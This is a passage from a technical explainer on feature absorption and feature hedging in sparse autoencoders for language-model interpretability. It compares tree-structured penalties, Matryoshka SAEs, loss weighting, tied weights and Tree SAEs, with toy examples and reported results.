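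*Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011), which reports the same experiment, explains that every document's code includes the topics near the root. Because the method learns the topics at the same time as the codes, those near the root have to become generic.

This is the closest thing to a direct link between the two fields. The method has no Dirichlet prior or level prior. Like an SAE, it minimises squared error plus a penalty on the code. With a tree-shaped penalty, this objective was enough to bring the stopwords to the root. But the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by hand and do not show the topics that a flat penalty produces from the same papers, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the tree.

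They did compare flat and tree-shaped penalties on other tasks. A classifier separating posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a religion newsgroup did about equally well with either kind of dictionary, though the researchers had removed stopwords from these posts. The tree helped more with images, reducing the reconstruction error from 0.721 to 0.659 when 90% of the pixels in small image patches were missing.

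Applying the penalty to an SAE also requires choosing the tree's shape before training. Jenatton and colleagues argue that training will arrange the learned components to fit it, which is plausible for 13 topics but less certain for tens of thousands of latents. Another problem is that a feature can have several parents. For example, "short" both starts with S and is an adjective. The nested HDP gave documents access to the whole tree for a similar reason.

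The tree rule may not hold exactly either. Jenatton and colleagues warn that requiring non-negative activations can turn off an ancestor while its descendants stay active, and an SAE's activations are also non-negative. Their method also searches for the best code for each input, whereas an SAE's encoder must produce it in a single step.

Even if separate latents give the lowest loss under a tree penalty, training may not find them. In Plascencia's experiments, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents had a larger effect than any change in the penalty or the amount of nesting, but even then the SAEs matched only 3.6% of the features.

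### General latents that must work alone

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each inside the next. The smallest consists of the first m₁ latents, the next of the first m₂, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it, and the loss adds up the errors:

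Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

In the example above, suppose the inner dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's, and the outer dictionary contains both. If the parent's latent fires at 1, the inner reconstruction lacks only the child, and its squared error is 1. If absorption stops the parent's latent from firing, the inner reconstruction lacks both features, and its squared error is 2. The outer dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly either way, so absorption adds 1 to the loss on every input that contains both features.

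A strong enough sparsity penalty could still make absorption worthwhile. If an L1 penalty with rate λ applies to both dictionaries, absorption reduces the total activity from 3 to 1.41. If the full dictionary also reconstructs the input exactly, absorption lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 0.63.

Topic modellers had ideas similar to the nested loss. Fitting the level proportions on held-out words kept Hofmann's parent topics in use, but mainly when the leaves had too little data to predict those words alone. The nested loss does not depend on a shortage of data, so training on more text should not weaken it. TraCo is closer to the nested loss, because each level of its topic hierarchy reconstructs the document separately.

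The nested loss protects a parent feature from absorption only if some dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If the smallest dictionary contains both, the original incentive to absorb remains. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the dictionary sizes at random during training, which would separate more pairs at some point, but fixed sizes gave slightly better results on Gemma 2 2B.

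### How well the nested loss works

Bussmann and colleagues first generated artificial data from a tree of features in which a child could appear only with its parent. The root feature was present in every input, so the decoder bias could represent it. An ordinary SAE still showed absorption further down the tree, where parent latents did not activate when their children were present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly, and its parent latents stayed active.

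They also studied a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a latent specific to that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general latent for female words that still fired on both names.

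The SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B had about 65,000 latents, and their smallest nested dictionary had 2,048. The table compares them with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number for each input vary.

| With 40 active latents on average | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 72% | 70% |

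Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption and lose little accuracy. Feeding their reconstructions back into the language model worsened its predictions about as much as using those of competing SAEs, particularly when more latents were active. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating individual concepts, and their performance mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

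### When a dictionary is too small

The nested loss can cause a different fault. An inner dictionary has too few latents for all the features, so a latent can reduce the error by including a little of a feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* introduces the term "feature hedging" for this. It resembles the case where an optimal dictionary mixes some of "labrador" into the latent for "dog".

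In another toy experiment with a single latent, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in a fifth of those. The latent learned mostly the parent, but in both the encoder and the decoder it was also about a quarter as similar to the child's direction as to the parent's.

If we ignore the bias and the sparsity penalty, a latent that points exactly at the parent leaves an average squared error of 0.05. The best mixture adds about 0.24 units of the child to each unit of the parent and lowers the error to 0.038. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this mixing because the child never appears without the parent, so the mixture fires on no additional inputs.

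Hedging and absorption differ in most respects:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latents | Both | Only one |
| Parent's encoder | Contains some of the child with a negative sign | Contains some of the child with a positive sign |
| Parent's decoder | Stays correct | Contains some of the child |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

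Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy, when two features are only correlated. If the correlation is positive, the latent can include some of the missing feature, and if it is negative, the latent can include a negative amount. A high L1 penalty prevented this mixing in one toy case with a weak positive correlation, but not when the correlation was negative.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in SAEs for real language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift accordingly. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the shift that random directions would give. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far stronger with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with about 65,000.

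In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

The smallest dictionary in the Gemma 2 2B experiment by Bussmann and colleagues falls in the range where hedging was strong. The absorption rate would not reveal hedging, because a parent latent that contains some of the child still fires when the child is present. A rate of 0.05 therefore shows that the letter latents rarely fail to fire when they should, but their directions could still be wrong. The better results on isolating concepts suggest that hedging did not cancel out the benefit.

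### Balancing the two faults

Absorption and hedging change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by multiplying the loss of each inner dictionary by a weight β. Setting β = 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and β = 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE.

In a toy model with one parent and three children, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, and an SAE whose parent latent learned only from the inner loss showed hedging. With β = 0.25, the parent latent was nearly perfect.

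On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five nested dictionaries and set each one's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including identifying a concept from a few latents, and absorption stayed low. But higher multiples did better on a test of removing unwanted associations, such as the one between nurses and women, and they could not fully explain why.

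They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the two faults for every feature, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. Like the level prior in a topic tree, β influences how general and specific content are divided, so the researcher's choice of β again affects the result.

### Sharing weights between encoder and decoder

Absorption in the toy models depends on a mismatch between the parent latent's encoder and its decoder. A tied SAE prevents this mismatch by using the same direction for both.

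If the parent's latent has direction f₁ and the child's feature f₂ is at right angles to it, the encoder computes the same value for f₁ as for f₁ + f₂. The latent therefore cannot fire when the parent is present alone but not when the child is present too. In the toy model with four features, tying the weights prevented absorption completely. It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions cannot all be at right angles, though reconstruction was no longer perfect.

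These toy results may not carry over to large SAEs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that in Top-K SAEs, a parent latent often has a positive value but loses its place to other latents with larger values. Tying the weights doesn't address that competition. It also doesn't prevent hedging, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. Chanin and colleagues used a tied SAE with one latent to show that mixing the child feature into the latent lowers the loss.

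### Building the tree into the autoencoder

The Tree SAE that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2026 comes closest to a topic tree. It arranges latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent below the top layer to either a parent or an imaginary root. A child with a parent can fire only if that parent fires, much as a document can reach a leaf only through the nodes above it. When the number of active latents is fixed, this removes the usual benefit of absorption, because silencing the parent would also silence the child.

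The loss also requires the first layer on its own to reconstruct the input, then the first two layers together, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the algorithm regularly reassigns children that have stopped firing to parents that are very active or reconstruct poorly, so the tree isn't completely fixed in advance. This avoids some of the difficulty of choosing a tree by hand, although each latent still has only one parent.

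Cao and colleagues compared several SAE designs on GPT-2 small, using about 24,000 latents. In most designs, 32 to 80 latents were active on average. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than ordinary Top-K SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but at larger sizes the two had similar amounts.

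A hierarchical design does not guarantee less absorption, however. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose each latent to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, gave the best reconstructions in this comparison but had clearly more absorption than ordinary Top-K SAEs. They resemble a residual topic model in this respect, but nothing requires the general latents to reconstruct the input well by themselves.

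In one Tree SAE, the absolute cosine similarity between parent and child directions averaged 0.044, so the child latents repeated little of their parents' directions, as in a residual design. This is weak evidence that the tree was responsible, because the average was also low in a Top-K SAE, at 0.060.

The rigid structure has drawbacks too. Tree SAEs had more latents that never fire than the other designs, and some of their parent-child pairs were still unrelated in meaning. Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer gate, which would not completely silence a child when its parent is inactive, might leave fewer latents unused. It would also relax the rule that discourages silencing the parent.
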